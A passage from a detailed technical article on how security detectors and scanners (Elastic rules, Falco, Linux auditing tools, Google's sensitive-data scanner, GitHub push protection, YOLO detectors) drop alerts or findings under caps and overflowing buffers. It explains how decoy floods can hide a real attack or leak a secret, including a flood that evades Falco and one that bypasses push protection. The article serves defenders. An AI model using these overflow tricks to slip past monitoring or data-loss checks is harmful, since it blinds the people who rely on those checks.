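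With this schedule, at most 200 of the 6,001 events in the example become alerts, and if the real attack is last in line, its alert is lost. The operator would need a look-back of about five hours for that alert to arrive late instead of being lost. Each run would then search about 50 times as much data, and Elastic warns that long look-backs add to the search load.

This reasoning is safest for custom query rules, where each event produces one alert. A threshold rule, by contrast, raises an alert when a group of events is large enough, and the groups can change as the rule's time window moves. Elastic's documentation is unclear about what happens to alerts over the cap for each rule type.

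In *Security alerts not generated for each document*, a user, nlcsdev, described loading thousands of vulnerability reports into Elastic 8.9.0 within seconds. More than 500 matched the rule. Sometimes 100 alerts appeared at every interval until there were 300 to 400, and then no more came. That looks like a rule that carries events over until its window has moved past them. However, a member of Elastic's staff pointed to a bug that could make the system skip events with identical timestamps, and nlcsdev accepted that explanation. The staff member also said that editing a rule in the web interface reset its limit to 100, which may be why the alerts came in hundreds although nlcsdev had raised the limit to 1,000.

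Carrying leftover events into the next run delays alerts instead of losing them, but the backlog also delays alerts for later attacks. Suppose a rule carried everything over, oldest first, and 120 events matched in every run for a day, 20 more than the limit. After 288 runs, 5,760 events would be waiting, and a new alert would take almost five hours to appear. Even after the flood stopped, any new attack that matched the rule would have to wait behind the backlog. A rule that drops its leftover events is back to normal at the first run after the flood.

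Some products limit how far behind their alerts can fall. LogScale, a log-analysis product formerly called Humio, has alerts that catch up after a delay. But Humio's *Filter alert errors and solutions* lists an error for alerts that are too far behind. When this error occurs, LogScale skips all events older than a set number of hours, so a long enough delay can cause missed alerts.

The same can happen in Elastic before a rule reaches its limit. If an event takes ten minutes to get from a server to the database, a rule that searches for events that occurred in the last six minutes will miss it. A flood that slows the delivery of events enough could therefore hide an attack without triggering the warning about the limit. To address this, Elastic lets the rule search by the time the event arrived in the database.

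### Grouping similar alerts

Elastic can also combine similar alerts into one, which it calls suppression. The operator chooses which fields to group by, such as source address or machine name, up to a limit of three or five depending on the version. Events with the same values in those fields produce a single alert with a count of the events. If 6,000 decoys come from one address and the rule groups by source address, the operator sees one alert instead of separate alerts for the first 100 decoys.

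Whether this also saves room under the limit depends on the type of rule. Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts* lists a maximum number of suppressed alerts for every type except custom queries:

| Type of rule | Maximum number of suppressed alerts |
|---|---|
| Custom query | No limit |
| Threshold, event correlation, ES\|QL (Elastic's query language), machine learning | Same as the rule's alert limit (100 by default) |
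| Indicator match (known bad addresses or files), new terms (values not seen before) | Five times the rule's alert limit (500 by default) |

Suppressed alerts count towards Elastic's cap per rule run, even though Elastic doesn't create them individually. With an event correlation rule, which looks for related events, a hundred decoys can use up the cap even if the operator sees only one line. Anyone who turns on grouping to protect against floods should check the rule type first.

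The choice of grouping fields also matters. Grouping by source address doesn't reduce a flood of alerts with random addresses, like those Stick and Snot could produce. Grouping by the name of the targeted machine would, but it would also put a real attack on that machine in the same group as the decoys. For custom query rules, the analyst can open the alert and see all the events behind it. For all other rule types, Elastic shows only the events tied to the alert it created, so the real attack may appear only as part of the count.

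An operator can also suppress further alerts for a set time, such as an hour. By default, this period ends early if someone closes the alert, and the next matching event creates a new alert. Operators can instead make the period always run in full. An analyst who closes a decoy alert would then get no alert about a real attack in the same group for the rest of the hour.

LogScale similarly keeps a list of values that have recently raised an alert, so that they don't raise another too soon. When the list is full, LogScale discards the oldest values, which can then trigger alerts again, according to Humio's *Legacy alert errors and solutions*. A flood of different values may therefore cause many repeated alerts, but filling the list doesn't suppress any.

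### What the operator sees

When an Elastic rule reaches its limit, a warning appears on the rule's page and in the log of its runs. An operator can learn from it that some alerts are missing, but not how many or which events they concerned. An analyst working through the general alert list can easily miss the warning. The table of rules has a status column, but Elastic's *Monitor rule executions* defines "Warning" as any run that finished and may have returned unexpected results. A rule that couldn't find the data it was supposed to search gets the same status.

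Since version 9.4, the details of a run also include the number of candidate alerts, meaning matches before Elastic removes duplicates and groups similar ones. The operator can compare this with the number of alerts created. A large difference may be due to grouping, for example, so it isn't a count of what the limit left out.

Elastic recommends checking a rule's alerts for anything unexpected, such as a faulty data source or a query that is too broad. Operators can then add exceptions or group similar alerts. This is sensible for a noisy rule, but during an attack, an exception broad enough to remove the decoys may also remove the real event.

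Elastic can automatically fill gaps when a rule didn't run, but this probably doesn't help after a flood. Elastic's *Fill rule execution gaps* lists a disabled rule and a failed run as typical reasons for a gap. A rule that reached its limit did run and searched the period it was supposed to, so by that definition it leaves no gap to fill.

The events remain in the database for as long as the company keeps its logs, so the operator can still recover the alerts by hand, but only if someone notices the warning and acts on it. Elastic's *Run detection rules on demand* describes how to rerun a rule over a chosen period, for instance when reviewing an incident. The limit presumably applies to that run too, so it makes sense to raise it first or split the period into short pieces.

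### Caps on active alerts and on emails

SolarWinds' software for monitoring servers and applications allows at most 1,000 active alerts at a time for each alert definition, its equivalent of a rule (*Active alert limit*). Above that, it creates no more alerts until the number falls back within the limit.

This limit is ten times as high as Elastic's default, but it doesn't reset every five minutes. While decoys keep 1,000 alerts active, the definition can't raise any new ones. But SolarWinds makes the overflow harder to miss, because it displays a warning and also sends the usual recipients a normal notification for the first alert above the limit.

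Quest's Active Administrator, which monitors changes to Windows user accounts and permissions, limits emails instead, by default to 100 alerts in 20 minutes. Quest's *email alert notifications in active administrator are missing* tells customers who are missing an email to look for the alert in a report, where it carries the comment "Failed (Limit Reached)". The limit can still delay the response to an attack, since people may not open the report until much later. But the report shows exactly which alerts they didn't receive, which Elastic's warning and Suricata's counter can't show.

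## Falco and system auditing: events lost without a warning

Falco, an open-source program that watches Linux machines for signs of an intrusion, can lose evidence before comparing it with any rule, whereas Suricata and Elastic can lose an alert after a rule has matched. Falco monitors system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. For example, one of its rules raises an alert when a web server starts a command shell.

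### A buffer of fixed size

A small component inside the kernel records each system call that Falco monitors, including its arguments, its result and the user who made it. It writes each record, called an event, to a buffer in memory that it shares with the main Falco program. The main program reads the events and checks them against its rules. According to Falco's documentation, each processor core has its own buffer of 8 MB by default, and operators can choose any size from 1 MB to 512 MB.

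Sysdig, the company that created Falco, explained in 2019 that if the buffer has no room for an event, the kernel component discards the event and adds one to a counter. The buffer limits what reaches the detector, so it is an admission cap rather than an output cap.

Decoys therefore don't need to trigger a rule. Any monitored call takes up space, and larger events take up more. Falco also can't prioritize severe events the way Suricata prioritizes high-ranking alerts, because it drops events before checking them against its rules. Falco's counter is also harder to interpret. An increase in Suricata's overflow counter means that at least one rule matched, while an increase of 1,000 in Falco's could mean 1,000 routine file operations, or 999 of them and the start of a malicious program.

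A lost event can also affect later alerts. Falco uses events to track running processes and their open files, and many rules depend on this information. If Falco misses the call that started a program, it may lack the information needed to recognise what that program does next. Falco can look up missing information afterwards, and version 0.44 reduced the overhead of doing so, according to Falco's release announcement. But a lookup shows only what is running at that moment, so it can't recover information about a program that has already finished.

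### The missing warning

Aviv Sasson reported the problem to Falco's maintainers, and it received the number CVE-2019-8339. OSV's *CVE-2019-8339* (2019) describes it as "a missing indicator for insufficient resources", meaning that Falco gave no warning when it ran out of buffer space. The flaw lets local users bypass detection in versions up to 0.14.0. Its severity is 5.5 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

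Sasson also supplied a test program that made about 20,000 system calls in half a second on a 16-core processor. Even a lightly loaded machine can make tens of thousands of calls per second, but each of these events was roughly a thousand times the usual size, so together they took up as much space as 20 million ordinary calls. When the maintainers raised the buffer from 8 to 128 MB per core, Falco lost no events.

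Buffer size probably explains this result. An ordinary event for opening a file takes about 66 bytes, so the whole flood came to about 1.3 GB. Sixteen buffers of 8 MB hold only 128 MB, while sixteen buffers of 128 MB hold 2 GB, enough for the entire flood even if Falco reads nothing in the meantime. At the same rate, a flood lasting a full second would produce 2.6 GB, and Falco would have to read about 600 MB during that second to avoid losses. A larger buffer helps with short bursts, much as a larger token bucket does, but not when events keep arriving faster than Falco can read them. Sysdig acknowledged that a determined attacker could always produce a flood large enough to cause losses.

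Falco already counted lost events before the disclosure. One option printed the total at shutdown, and another regularly wrote the count to a statistics file. But like Snort's and Suricata's counters, these figures were separate from the alerts. Falco's maintainers treated this separation as a security flaw and fixed it.

### How Falco reports lost events

Since version 0.15.0, Falco can respond to lost events by raising an alert, writing a message to its log, or exiting. Sysdig called this the most important of the changes, because operators no longer had to watch a separate file. The same version also reads the buffer more often when it contains events, and no longer waits for information about containers (isolated environments in which programs run). These changes reduce ordinary losses, so a warning is more likely to mean that something is wrong.

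The alert is a better overflow signal than a counter because it goes to the people who read the other alerts. The main program creates it from the counter, so it doesn't need space in the overflowed buffer. It can't identify the missing events, but it gives the number lost in the last second, so an investigator knows when to look for other evidence.

Exiting is a more doubtful response. Falco observes the machine but doesn't block anything, so exiting only resembles failing closed. Every program continues to run, including the attacker's, and Falco no longer watches any of them. Exiting makes sense only if something else reacts to it, for example by isolating the machine. Otherwise, an attacker could use a flood to switch off the detector.

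Falco's *Kernel Events*, the documentation for version 0.43, describes the same responses. Falco checks the counters every second and acts if it has lost any events. An operator can also set it to ignore losses, and an empty list of responses has the same effect, so a careless edit to the settings can make Falco lose events without a warning again, as it did in 2019. Falco has since reached version 0.45.2, and the announcement of 0.44 mentions no change to these responses.

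Falco has not throttled ordinary alerts by default since version 0.33, but according to the documentation for version 0.34, it still limits warnings about lost events to one every 30 seconds (Falco). This is enough to reveal a flood, but each warning covers only one second, so adding them up would greatly understate the loss in a long flood. In at least some versions, Falco by default also sends a warning only when it loses more than 10% of the last second's events.

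Falco's troubleshooting guide gives the example of a 96-core server that handles about 93,000 events per second. With a 10% threshold, this server could lose 9,300 events in a second without a message. According to the guide, losses of 1% to 2% are acceptable on the busiest servers, or roughly 930 to 1,900 events per second on this one. Tolerating such losses is reasonable for an operator who would otherwise get a warning every 30 seconds all year and soon ignore it, but it is less reassuring to someone investigating a break-in, which may involve only a few dozen important calls.

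Falco's newer counters group lost events into broad types, such as opening files, connecting to a network and starting programs. An operator could therefore tolerate some lost file events but investigate whenever Falco loses an event for a program starting.

Operators can also monitor fewer types of call, which leaves more room in the buffer for the rest. An attacker can then flood the buffer only with calls that Falco still records, but Falco can't detect anything that depends on the other calls. The guide also recommends simplifying the rules, because Falco processes its main stream of events one at a time in a single thread. Version 0.44 included groundwork for using several threads but did not yet use them.

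Filtering in the kernel would keep irrelevant events out of the buffer. But the filter would run while the monitored program waits, which could slow the program down, and it would have only the raw call, without the context many rules need.

### One process can crowd out the others

Auditing systems record system calls so that investigators can later reconstruct how an intruder got in and what they did. In most of them, a single program, the collector, reads the events of every process on the machine.

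In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a single process produces more events than the collector can handle. They call such a process a super producer. It needs no administrator rights, and the attacker doesn't have to control it, since enough requests to a complex website can turn the website's own software into one.

The collector can then respond in one of two ways, and both can help an attacker. If it has a fixed amount of computing power, it discards events, including events from other processes. If it takes as much computing power as it needs, it keeps the events but slows down everything else on the machine.

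Jiang and colleagues tested three widely used tools that discard events: Sysdig, which shares much of its code with Falco; LTTng, which traces what Linux does; and Linux Audit, the auditing system built into Linux. They ran a script that produced events for 30 seconds with one process per core. On virtual machines with one core, Sysdig lost 31% of the events and LTTng lost none. With 32 cores, Sysdig lost 98.5% and LTTng lost 71.9%. Linux Audit lost nearly everything as soon as the script reached 1% of its top speed.

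More cores make the problem worse because they add producers but not collectors. If one thread can handle 69% of the events from one core, it can handle only about 2% of the events from 32 cores, which is close to Sysdig's result.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to hide an actual break-in. A 16-core server hosted one customer's social network and another customer's small site, which had a security flaw. The researchers simulated 20 visitors to the social network, waited a few minutes for the collector to become overloaded, and broke into the small site. They counted an attempt as successful only if the log contained no trace of the connection between the attacker and the small site.

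| Tool | Attempts that left no trace, default settings | Attempts that left no trace, separate processor quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 120 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng | 107 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| Linux Audit | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| NODROP (their own system) | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The processor quotas made almost no difference because the social network never exceeded its quota. The extra work happened in the collector, which processes both websites' events together.

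These success rates are higher than the loss rates alone would suggest. Suppose a break-in leaves 50 events and the collector has a 98.5% chance of losing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it loses all 50 is 0.985^50, or about 47%. Success rates near 100% therefore suggest that the connection left only a few events or that the losses came in long runs, which could happen if a buffer stayed full. In either case, an investigator can't count on finding even a fragment of the attack in the log.

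The study did not test Falco itself. Falco's losses could be lower because it normally ignores some calls, including the one the 30-second script used repeatedly to write data. The flood of visitors to the social network would be harder to filter out because a busy website makes many kinds of calls.

### Why larger buffers and shorter logs didn't help

Jiang and colleagues repeated the 30-second test with the largest buffers the machines could handle without crashing. These were 768 MB per core for Sysdig and LTTng, and a queue of 77,000 messages for Linux Audit.

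| Events lost on virtual machines | 1 core, original buffer | 1 core, largest buffer | 32 cores, original buffer | 32 cores, largest buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31% | 19.3% | 98.5% | 86.1% |
| LTTng | 0% | 0% | 71.9% | 49.5% |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | 99.2% | Nearly all | 99.6% |

This result is consistent with the test in which Falco lost nothing with 128 MB, because that flood lasted half a second and fitted into the buffers, while this one lasted 30 seconds. Larger buffers also slowed the machine. When Jiang and colleagues raised the size from 8 to 768 MB, it produced events 35% more slowly in the same stress test.

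Another idea is to remove redundant events before they reach the collector, but this prevents losses only if the removal is faster than the collector. Jiang and colleagues built CPR, a well-known reduction method, into Sysdig's kernel component. It removed more than 70% of the events, but each core could process only 2,000 events per second, while a super producer can easily generate 100,000. In this version, programs had to wait whenever the buffer was full, so other applications on the machine almost halted.

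Giving the collector more computing power also shifted the damage to other programs. The server hosting the two websites became overloaded at about 34,000 packets per second without a collector, but at 15,000 with either of two versions of Sysdig that tried to keep every event. An attacker who only wanted to take the server down would need less than half as much traffic. Under separate processor quotas, the version that made programs wait for the collector to catch up reduced the other website's performance by up to 83.7%.

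Jiang and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler option of a rate limit for each process. A suitable limit is hard to choose when normal activity varies so much, and an attacker could stay below it by spreading the flood over several processes.

### A separate share for each process

NODROP, the system that Jiang and colleagues propose, makes each process do the work of recording its own events. Every thread, a sequence of instructions that runs within a process, gets its own buffer:

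1. The thread makes a system call. The kernel carries it out, and NODROP writes the event to the thread's buffer.
2. If the buffer still has room, the thread continues as usual.
3. If the buffer is full or the thread is about to end, NODROP pauses the thread and runs a small piece of code that processes the events, for example by saving them to a file. This uses the thread's own processor time.
4. The thread continues with an empty buffer.

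A process that makes a million calls therefore has to wait while NODROP records a million events, so a flood mostly slows down the process that causes it. The collector loses no events because no thread can overwrite its own events or another thread's. NODROP lost no events in any of the tests.

Separate shares protect quiet processes even without the waiting. Suppose a collector can process 100,000 events per second from ten processes. Nine of them produce 1,000 events per second each, and the tenth produces a million. With a shared queue, the collector keeps about one event in ten from every process. If each process instead has a share of 10,000 events per second, the nine quiet processes lose nothing.

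With fixed shares, a process can still hide its own attack by flooding its own share. And if the attacker starts another 990 processes, each share shrinks to 100 events per second, so the quiet processes lose 90% of their events. Shares per user or per container would make this harder, as long as the attacker can't easily create more users or containers. NODROP avoids both problems because it delays a process instead of discarding its events, and because the operating system's existing processor quotas also cover the time spent recording events.

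Elastic's cap per rule and Tedesco and Aickelin's bucket for each attack step also divide a limit into shares, but by type of alert. That helps when the decoys look different from the attack. Dividing by source helps when the decoys come from a different place than the attack, as they did in the experiment with the two websites.

NODROP increased the running time of applications by an average of 6.58% compared with Linux without auditing. This was 6.30% lower than with Sysdig, but some results differed greatly from the average. On a virtual machine with 32 cores and no flood, a program that simulates a mail server ran 19.1% slower with NODROP and 8.6% slower with Sysdig. The program used a single core, so Sysdig could do its work on an idle one, while NODROP had to interrupt the program.

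NODROP also runs its recording code inside the memory of programs that may be hostile. It protects the code by placing it at a random address and using a processor feature that blocks the program from accessing it. The code temporarily has more privileges than the program around it, so a mistake in this protection could be serious. Even when NODROP records every event, some contents may be missing because, like Sysdig, it cuts off large values, such as data read from a file, after 80 bytes.

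### Losses under ordinary loads

The following year, Sekar, Kimm and Aich showed in *eAudit* that auditing systems can lose most events even without an attacker. They tested the systems with a single-threaded program that simulates a mail server. Of two research systems, CamFlow lost about 66% of the events checked and ProvBPF lost 98%. Sysdig captured everything only after they slowed the program to about a third of its normal speed.

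CamFlow's result is surprising because Jiang and colleagues list it among the systems that add computing power to avoid losses, though they tested that approach with their own Sysdig-based version. In the later tests, CamFlow began to lose events when its logging process had used up a full core.

The two studies also disagree about Linux Audit. Sekar and colleagues found that it lost no records but slowed programs by a factor of five to eight. The difference may come from the settings, since Linux Audit can either make programs wait for space in its queue or discard their records. Their test load was also much lighter than a super producer's.

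On a newer machine with 12 cores, Sysdig lost about 60% of the events from the mail server program and more than 95% in the worst case. Tracee and Tetragon, two other monitoring tools, lost about 90% of the mail server events, although their developers may not have intended them to record every system call. Sysdig lost almost nothing while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, which takes a lot of computing but relatively few system calls.

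Sekar and colleagues' own system, eAudit, lost no events in these tests, even at about 17 million calls per second. It still uses a shared buffer and a single collector, but handles each event with much less work. Its records average 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for Linux Audit. It also collects 100 events on each core before moving them to the shared buffer as a batch, and wakes the collector only after every eighth batch.

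On the 12-core machine, writing to the shared buffer takes about 0.8 microseconds and waking the collector takes about 2.9. If eAudit did both for every event, each event would take 3.7 microseconds, and eAudit could handle only about 270,000 events per second. Batching reduces the time per event to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds. Without batching, eAudit lost up to 60% of events in some tests.

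In two of the tests, the collector used 4% to 5% as much processor time as the monitored program. Across all the tests, programs took about 18% longer to finish, or 5.8% longer excluding the three that Sekar and colleagues designed to make as many calls as possible.

An attacker can't overload a collector that handles events faster than the machine can produce them, so there is less need for separate shares. But whether a collector can keep up depends on the size of the events. When Sekar and colleagues added 128 to 160 bytes to each record, making it about as large as Sysdig's, eAudit lost some data under the 12-core load. Anyone who relies on speed alone should therefore test with large events as well as many events, since large events overflowed Falco's buffer in 2019.

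Large buffers also carry the risk that an intruder who takes control of the machine can delete events still waiting in memory. In tests on one core, Sysdig typically had about 35,000 events waiting and eAudit about 430. eAudit also passes on the most important calls immediately, such as those that start a program or change a user's privileges, so typically only about four of its waiting events were of this kind.

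## Google's sensitive-data scanner: a truncated list of spans

The detectors described so far mostly send their results to people. Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection, which looks for private information in text and images, often sends its results to another program. That program may use them to black out card numbers or email addresses before a document goes to someone else. A person might not check the document first, so missing findings can easily go unnoticed.

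### From a span to a masked document

A developer sends the service some text and names the types of information to look for, which Google calls infoTypes. Types for email addresses and passport numbers are built in, and a company can add its own, such as a pattern for its access keys. For each match, the service returns the type, a likelihood and the position in the text. Google Cloud's *When to use text classification and redaction* gives the example of a message containing an email address, a medical provider's number and a driver's license number. The scanner reports the email address as EMAIL_ADDRESS, with the likelihood LIKELY, at position 72.

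To mask the address, a client program replaces the characters between the start and the end of the span. According to Google Cloud's *InspectResult*, the service gives each position in both bytes and characters. An accented letter takes up more than one byte, so the two counts differ after it, and a client that confuses them will mask the wrong characters. The client should also work from the end of the document to the beginning, because replacing a long address with three asterisks moves everything after it.

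The likelihood has five levels, from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY. It measures how well the text fits the type, not how much harm a leak would do. By default, the service returns only findings rated POSSIBLE or higher.

In the example, the scanner returns six findings for three pieces of text. It rates three of the findings VERY_UNLIKELY: the provider's number as a possible Canadian health number and as a possible British taxpayer reference, and the license number as a possible Canadian passport. The default threshold would remove these three. A company that lowers the threshold to catch more sensitive data therefore also fills the list faster, in this example twice as fast.

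### Three limits that end gradually

Google Cloud's *InspectConfig* describes three limits on the number of findings. They work differently for text that a client sends directly and for jobs that scan stored files.

| Limit on findings | Text sent directly | Jobs that scan stored files |
|---|---|---|
| Per item, such as a file | The service ignores this setting | The operator's value, but inspection ends gradually |
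| Per request or job | The operator's value or 3,000, whichever is lower, but inspection ends gradually | The operator's value, but inspection ends gradually |
| Per infoType | The operator's value; Google doesn't specify whether it is hard | The operator's value, but inspection ends gradually |

Google doesn't describe any of these limits as hard. An inspection that reaches one stops gradually, so the service can return several times as many findings as the limit allows. The documentation used to give stricter maximums for scans of stored data. Google once gave 1,000 findings per item, whatever the operator set, and Google Cloud later gave 2,000.

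The size limit is firmer, at 0.5 MB of text per direct request, and Google Cloud refers customers with larger files to storage jobs. That limit does little to prevent an overflow, since 3,000 email addresses of 20 characters each take up only about 60 KB.

Because the inspection stops gradually, tests can mislead developers. The scanner might return all 3,500 findings in a test document one day and fewer on another. A client should therefore never assume that an overflow produces exactly 3,000 findings.

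In a storage job, the job-wide limit covers all files together. If an operator sets it to 10,000 and sets no other limit, one file full of decoys can use it up before the job reaches the other files. With an additional limit of 100 per file, using it up would take roughly 100 such files. The per-file limit applies to each file separately, much as Elastic's cap applies to each detection rule.

### Why "arbitrary" is not "random"

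The service returns a field called findingsTruncated with the findings to warn that they may be an incomplete, arbitrary subset. Google says this can happen because the input was too large or because the server reached the maximum resources for a single call. It recommends dividing the input into smaller batches.

The flag is easier to find than Suricata's overflow counter because it is in the same response as the list. But it doesn't include a count, so a client can't tell whether 10,000 findings are missing, or one, or none. Google also doesn't list reaching a limit on findings among the reasons for truncation. The flag is probably set in that case too, but a careful client should treat a list at or above the limit as incomplete even if the flag is false.

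An arbitrary choice is one that the service makes no promise about, which is different from a random choice. Google Cloud's *Aggregate functions* makes this distinction for a database function that returns a value from any one row of a group, describing the choice of row as "nondeterministic, not random". The documentation for the PostgreSQL database warns that a query with a limit but no sort order returns an unpredictable subset of the rows. In practice, such a query often returns whichever rows the database reaches first, and these may be the same every time until an update or a change in the data alters the order.

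The scanner doesn't select findings by severity either. A service that stops early can't identify the most serious findings, because it hasn't scanned the rest of the text. Even a complete list sorted by likelihood would not put them first, because an address at example.com is a valid match for an email address and could rank as high as a real password.

The slot model's K/N formula for random choice therefore doesn't apply here. The client couldn't calculate it anyway, because K is unknown (the limits end gradually) and so is N (the flag has no count). The chance that a single real finding is returned could be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how the server processes the text. Scanning the same document ten times may not help, because the server may return the same subset each time.

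### One key among 3,500 test addresses

Suppose a software company wants to share a log file with a supplier. The file contains 3,500 harmless test email addresses and, near the end, one real key to the company's database. The company's program sends the text to Google's service to check for email addresses and keys. Assume the service stops after finding 3,000 addresses and returns them with findingsTruncated set to true.

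The documentation is compatible with three ways the service might choose which 3,000 of the 3,501 findings to list. If it chose at random, the key would have an 86% chance of being on the list. If it scanned from the beginning and stopped after 3,000 findings, it would always miss the key. If it looked for keys before addresses, it would always find the key.

The first client program ignores the flag and masks only the listed spans. It produces a file with 3,000 masked addresses, 500 legible ones and a legible key. A person might notice the 500 addresses, but if a program forwards the file automatically, the supplier receives the key in a file the company believes is clean. The developer's tests may not reveal the mistake, since the program works correctly on every document with a short list.

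The second client follows Google's advice and splits the text in half, then scans each half. If the addresses are spread evenly, each half has about 1,750 findings, so both lists are complete and the client masks every finding, including the key. If either list is still truncated, the client splits that half again.

A cut through the middle of the key could leave two fragments that the scanner doesn't recognise. A cut could also separate a finding from its context, because an operator can set rules that raise or lower the likelihood of a finding if a certain word appears within a window of at most 1,000 characters, including the finding itself. If neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 characters, at least one piece contains both the finding and its whole window. Google doesn't specify how much context its built-in detectors use, so a larger overlap is safer. The client must then add each piece's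 starting position to the spans found in it and remove duplicates.

Splitting also takes more requests. The log file needs three, one for the whole text and one for each half. A 0.5 MB text filled with 20-character addresses would contain about 25,000 of them. Repeated halving would bring every piece below 3,000 findings only at 16 pieces, after 31 requests. Google allows each project 10,000 requests a minute in total, but only 100 at some regional endpoints. Three such texts a minute would use 93 of those 100, and all applications in the project share the quota. Starting with 16 pieces would take 16 requests instead of 31.

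The third client withholds any document with a truncated list until someone has checked it. This keeps the key safe no matter how the server selected its findings. But the client would also withhold an ordinary list of 3,500 customers, and anyone who can add text to a document can delay it. Such delays are acceptable for a file that isn't urgent, but hardly for a customer service chat.

The second approach is usually the best, with the third as a fallback. The flag can also mean that the server ran out of resources, and smaller pieces may not fix that. After a few rounds of splitting, the client should stop and withhold the document.

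### Keeping decoys out of the list

The company could also have prevented the overflow by scanning twice, once for keys alone and once for everything else. Test addresses would then take up no space in the first list, and a decoy would have to look like a key to get into it. This requires one extra request per document, which seems worthwhile for the few types of information that would do the most damage if exposed.

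A limit per infoType looks like a simpler solution. Capping email addresses at 100 would leave plenty of room for the key if the scan continues after reaching that limit, but Google doesn't specify whether it does. The cap would be useful for a report to a security team, which doesn't need to see all 3,500 addresses. It would be a mistake for masking, because the client would leave 3,400 addresses legible, and in another document they might belong to real people.

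Operators can also set exclusion rules, for example to drop every address on a list of known test accounts. Google runs these rules after the other inspection rules, but doesn't specify whether the findings they remove still count towards the limit. An operator who relies on exclusions to make room for other findings should test this first.

### Masking inside the detector

Most companies that want masked text don't need the list of spans, because Google's de-identification function finds and masks the sensitive passages in a single call. Google Cloud's *De-identifying sensitive data* shows that the client gets back the text with those passages replaced, along with a summary of the number of replacements for each type. In the log file example, the summary would have one entry for the 3,500 addresses and one for the single key.

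The limits on findings don't apply to this function. Google doesn't explain why for text, but the reason is probably the same as for its image redaction. A partial list is still useful to someone checking whether a document contains personal data, but a partly masked document is dangerous because it looks fully masked.

A list of spans grows with every decoy, so at some point the service has to cut it. The masked text stays about as long as the original. The summary grows only with the number of types, and a request can include at most 150 of these, so a million test addresses would change one number in it. Designers can therefore keep decoys from displacing real findings by having the detector mask the text itself, so that it doesn't have to pass a capped list of findings to another program.

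This doesn't remove every limit. Google's *Cloud Data Loss Prevention (DLP) API* mentions limits on the function's input and output size, and masked text can be longer than the original if the client replaces short addresses with a longer label. Google's guide to the function also lists a maximum number of results among the settings a client can send, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that such limits don't apply. A developer can check whether the maximum applies by masking a document with 10,000 addresses and searching the result for any that remain. Even without a maximum, the function masks only what the scanner recognises, so a key in an unfamiliar format stays legible.

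Google uses the same scanner in Model Armor, a service that checks what people send to language models and what the models answer. Its result contains the list of findings, the truncation flag, and a separate field that reports a match if the scanner found anything (Google Cloud). A client that blocks on this field doesn't depend on which findings made it onto the list. The client should also check the field that shows whether the inspection ran successfully, because a scan that didn't run can't show that a text is clean.

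Bifrost, a program that passes requests between applications and language models, uses Model Armor in this way. It blocks a text if Model Armor reports a blocking match. If Model Armor returns a masked version, Bifrost passes that on instead of the original. Bifrost doesn't have to do its own masking from a list of spans in either case.

### GitHub's limits on code flaws and secrets

GitHub's code scanning, by contrast, keeps the most severe results when a run exceeds its cap of 5,000. In 2021, GitHub's *Managing code scanning alerts for your repository* said only that GitHub ignored any results above 5,000 per upload. That suggests GitHub kept the first 5,000 results and would have dropped a serious flaw at the end of a long file.

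The older kind of rule remains in a version of the product for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for software development. This version also keeps 5,000 results per run, but according to Microsoft, it sorts them only if a security field in the results is filled in. Otherwise it takes 5,000 results "as they arrived". Whether the cap keeps the highest-ranked results or the first to arrive can therefore depend on the scanning tool. If a tool lists its results file by file, someone who contributes code may be able to influence the order through file names. A team that uses such a tool should check whether it fills in the security field.

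Both products also limit the number of locations within each result. A scanner can report a flaw that appears in many places in the code as one result, which saves slots in the list. GitHub accepts up to 1,000 locations per result but includes only 100. The Azure version also keeps 100 but shows only the first. A developer who fixes that location may think the flaw is gone, although the next scan should still find the others.

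GitHub also looks for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that developers have left in their code by mistake. Its push protection checks new code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload, called a push, if it finds a supported type of secret. GitHub displays at most five secrets at a time on the command line, so a developer whose push contains 12 has to remove them in three rounds. The limit is a nuisance, but it doesn't let a secret through, because GitHub blocks the push even if it doesn't display every secret.

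Another limit does let secrets through. GitHub doesn't block a secret that already has an alert, since it is in the repository anyway. But according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*, push protection doesn't block a push at all if it contains more than 1,000 of these known secrets, so a new secret in the same push would apparently get through too. Few projects have that many known secrets, but one with a large collection of fake test keys might, and its developers could easily believe that push protection still covers them. Removing the old secrets from the files would restore the protection.

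Push protection can also fail open. If a push is too large to scan in time, GitHub may let it through, then scan it afterwards and create alerts if needed. In public repositories, push protection skips pushes larger than 50 MB. A late alert can't undo the leak, since someone may already have copied the code. The alert is still useful because the owner can revoke a leaked key, unlike a leaked home address.

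## Object detectors: limits on the number of boxes

An object detector finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in camera images. It reports each one as a detection, which consists of a box around the object, a label and a confidence score. An attacker can alter the image to make the detector report objects that don't exist, and these phantom boxes are the decoys. A program that masks a log file has time to split the file and scan it again, but a self-driving car needs its list of obstacles within about 33 to 100 milliseconds.

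Most research on phantom boxes deals with attacks that slow the detector down, so there are many measurements of speed but few of how many real objects go missing.

### From candidate boxes to detections

Many of the experiments use YOLO, a family of fast detectors. For a given image size, a YOLO model always produces the same number of candidate boxes, and in a normal image it gives most of them very low scores. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues explain how software from Ultralytics, a company that maintains several YOLO versions, turns these candidates into detections:

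1. It discards every candidate with a confidence score below a threshold, commonly 0.25.
2. It sorts the remaining candidates by confidence and keeps at most 30,000.
3. It removes duplicates, because a model usually draws several boxes around the same object. This step, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, discards all boxes that overlap it too much, and then does the same with the next remaining box.
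4. It keeps the highest-scoring boxes up to a final limit, which is 300 by default.

The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 1,000 pixels each that share 700 pixels cover 1,300 in total, so their overlap is 700/1,300, or 0.54. With a typical threshold of 0.45, suppression would discard the box with the lower score.

Only some of these limits reduce the detector's own work:

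| Limit | Size | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the model passes on | 25,000 for YOLOv5, 8,000 for YOLOv8 | The work of suppression |
| Candidates entering suppression | 30,000 | The work of suppression, but these models never reach it |
| Detections in the final list | 300 by default | The report and the work of later stages |

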